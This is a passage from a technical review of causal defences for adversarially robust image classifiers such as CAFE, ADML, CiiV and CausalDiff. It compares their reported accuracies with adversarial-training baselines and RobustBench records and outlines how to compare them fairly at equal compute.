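Even CAFE's best ResNet-18 result, 48.5% in combination with HELP, is lower than the ADML paper's result for standard adversarial training with nothing added.

Both papers used 120 epochs of training, a cyclic learning rate, and ten PGD steps of about 0.0072 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the learning rate was 0.1 for CAFE and 0.5 for ADML, and the ADML paper reports early stopping, which the CAFE paper doesn't mention.

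Early stopping matters because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. After a certain point, further training makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Keeping the best version saved during training avoids this loss with almost no extra computation. The higher learning rate may also have helped, but the results in the two papers aren't enough to separate its effect from that of early stopping.

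Tang and colleagues may have had the same problem. As printed, their schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 10, 100 and 105. If the 10 is not a misprint, the network trained for 90 epochs at a low learning rate, when this kind of overfitting tends to set in. They don't mention early stopping either.

This weakens the case for CAFE considerably. Its extra loss could reduce overfitting, and early stopping might have provided some of the same gain without the extra computation. CAFE's smaller gains with stronger training methods are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Adding CAFE to the 49.5% baseline would help test it.

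The claim that CiiV matches adversarial training also depends on the weak baseline. CiiV alone falls about six points short of the 49.5% network. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 54.21%, which would still be an improvement if the score held under a proper attack on the random inputs. ADML does best in this comparison because its six-point gain is over the strong baseline.

### The strongest adversarially trained networks

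On RobustBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey scored 75.28%. Such results come from much larger networks and extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the robustness of adversarially trained networks grows with network size and with the amount and quality of the data, then used the results to allocate computing more efficiently. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing is available, partly because some perturbations within the allowed size change an image enough to mislead people too. *MeanSparse* (2024) then raised the record to 75.28% by modifying the activations of an already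 trained network, without a larger training run.

Training with generated images also helps small networks. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an undated copy of part of the leaderboard, which lists a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, at 58.50% robust accuracy after training with 100 million generated images. That is four points above CiiV with adversarial training and three above ADML with standard training. ADML with AWP reached 59.7% on ResNet-18 without generated images, a remarkable result if it holds up.

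Among causal defences with an ordinary network, ADML comes closest to the top of the leaderboard, with a best result of 70.5% using generated images. Lee and colleagues obtained this by adding ADML to the method of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which scored 64.0% on its own with a WideResNet-28-10. Zhang and colleagues measured 70.90% on 512 test images for a network trained by the same 2023 method without ADML. Their result was probably higher than 64.0% because they used a larger network and more generated images. Scaling up adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the score about as much as adding ADML did. Nobody seems to have combined ADML with the largest networks, where there may be less room for improvement.

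Zhang and colleagues also tested two other causal forms of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CausalAdv's accuracy was 8.76% with one network and 24.36% with another, and DICE's was 37.51%. Both methods did much better against StAdv, an attack that moves pixels, with DICE reaching 82.46%. The leaderboard's l∞ ranking doesn't measure robustness to this kind of attack.

None of the seven causal defences seems to have an entry on RobustBench. CiiV, CausalIB and CausalDiff would not qualify in their published form, because the leaderboard requires a deterministic forward pass. It also excludes defences that run an optimisation for each test image, as CausalDiff does. Networks trained with CAFE, ADML or HICAT would qualify. Luo and colleagues use a robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench's collection to locate the objects in HICAT's training images.

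A RobustBench entry would be particularly useful for ADML, whose gains shrink under stronger attacks, because RobustBench accepts results from better attacks and adaptive evaluations alongside its standard test. Such a listing shows, for example, that GAIRAT's reweighting brought almost no visible benefit. In the copy of RobustBench on Carlini's website, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with GAIRAT and extra data scores 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method with the same architecture and extra data.

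### A comparison at equal cost

A fair comparison would give adversarial training the same resources as the causal method. For CAFE, these include the compute used to train the first robust network, h and g. The same compute would allow about 360 epochs of plain adversarial training. Training on the original 50,000 images for that long would mostly cause overfitting, so the baseline should use the extra compute for generated images or a larger network. The tester would choose each method's learning rate and stopping point using validation images, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

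Controls can isolate the effect of the causal component, which matching the amount of computation alone cannot do. CAFE with inverse adversarial examples and ADML with a constant weight would take almost the same time to train as the originals, so extra computation could not explain any remaining difference in robustness.

CiiV should be compared with adversarial training that uses RandAugment. The comparison should include CiiV's two-mask version, which is the most likely to save computation.

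A fair comparison with CausalDiff would allow each system the same time per test image. A natural competitor would purify the image and then classify it with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. By the published timings, this would take about 0.3 seconds, leaving more than four and a half seconds to purify further copies and take a majority vote. The tester would have to run the same adaptive attack on both systems and report how much computation the attack used.
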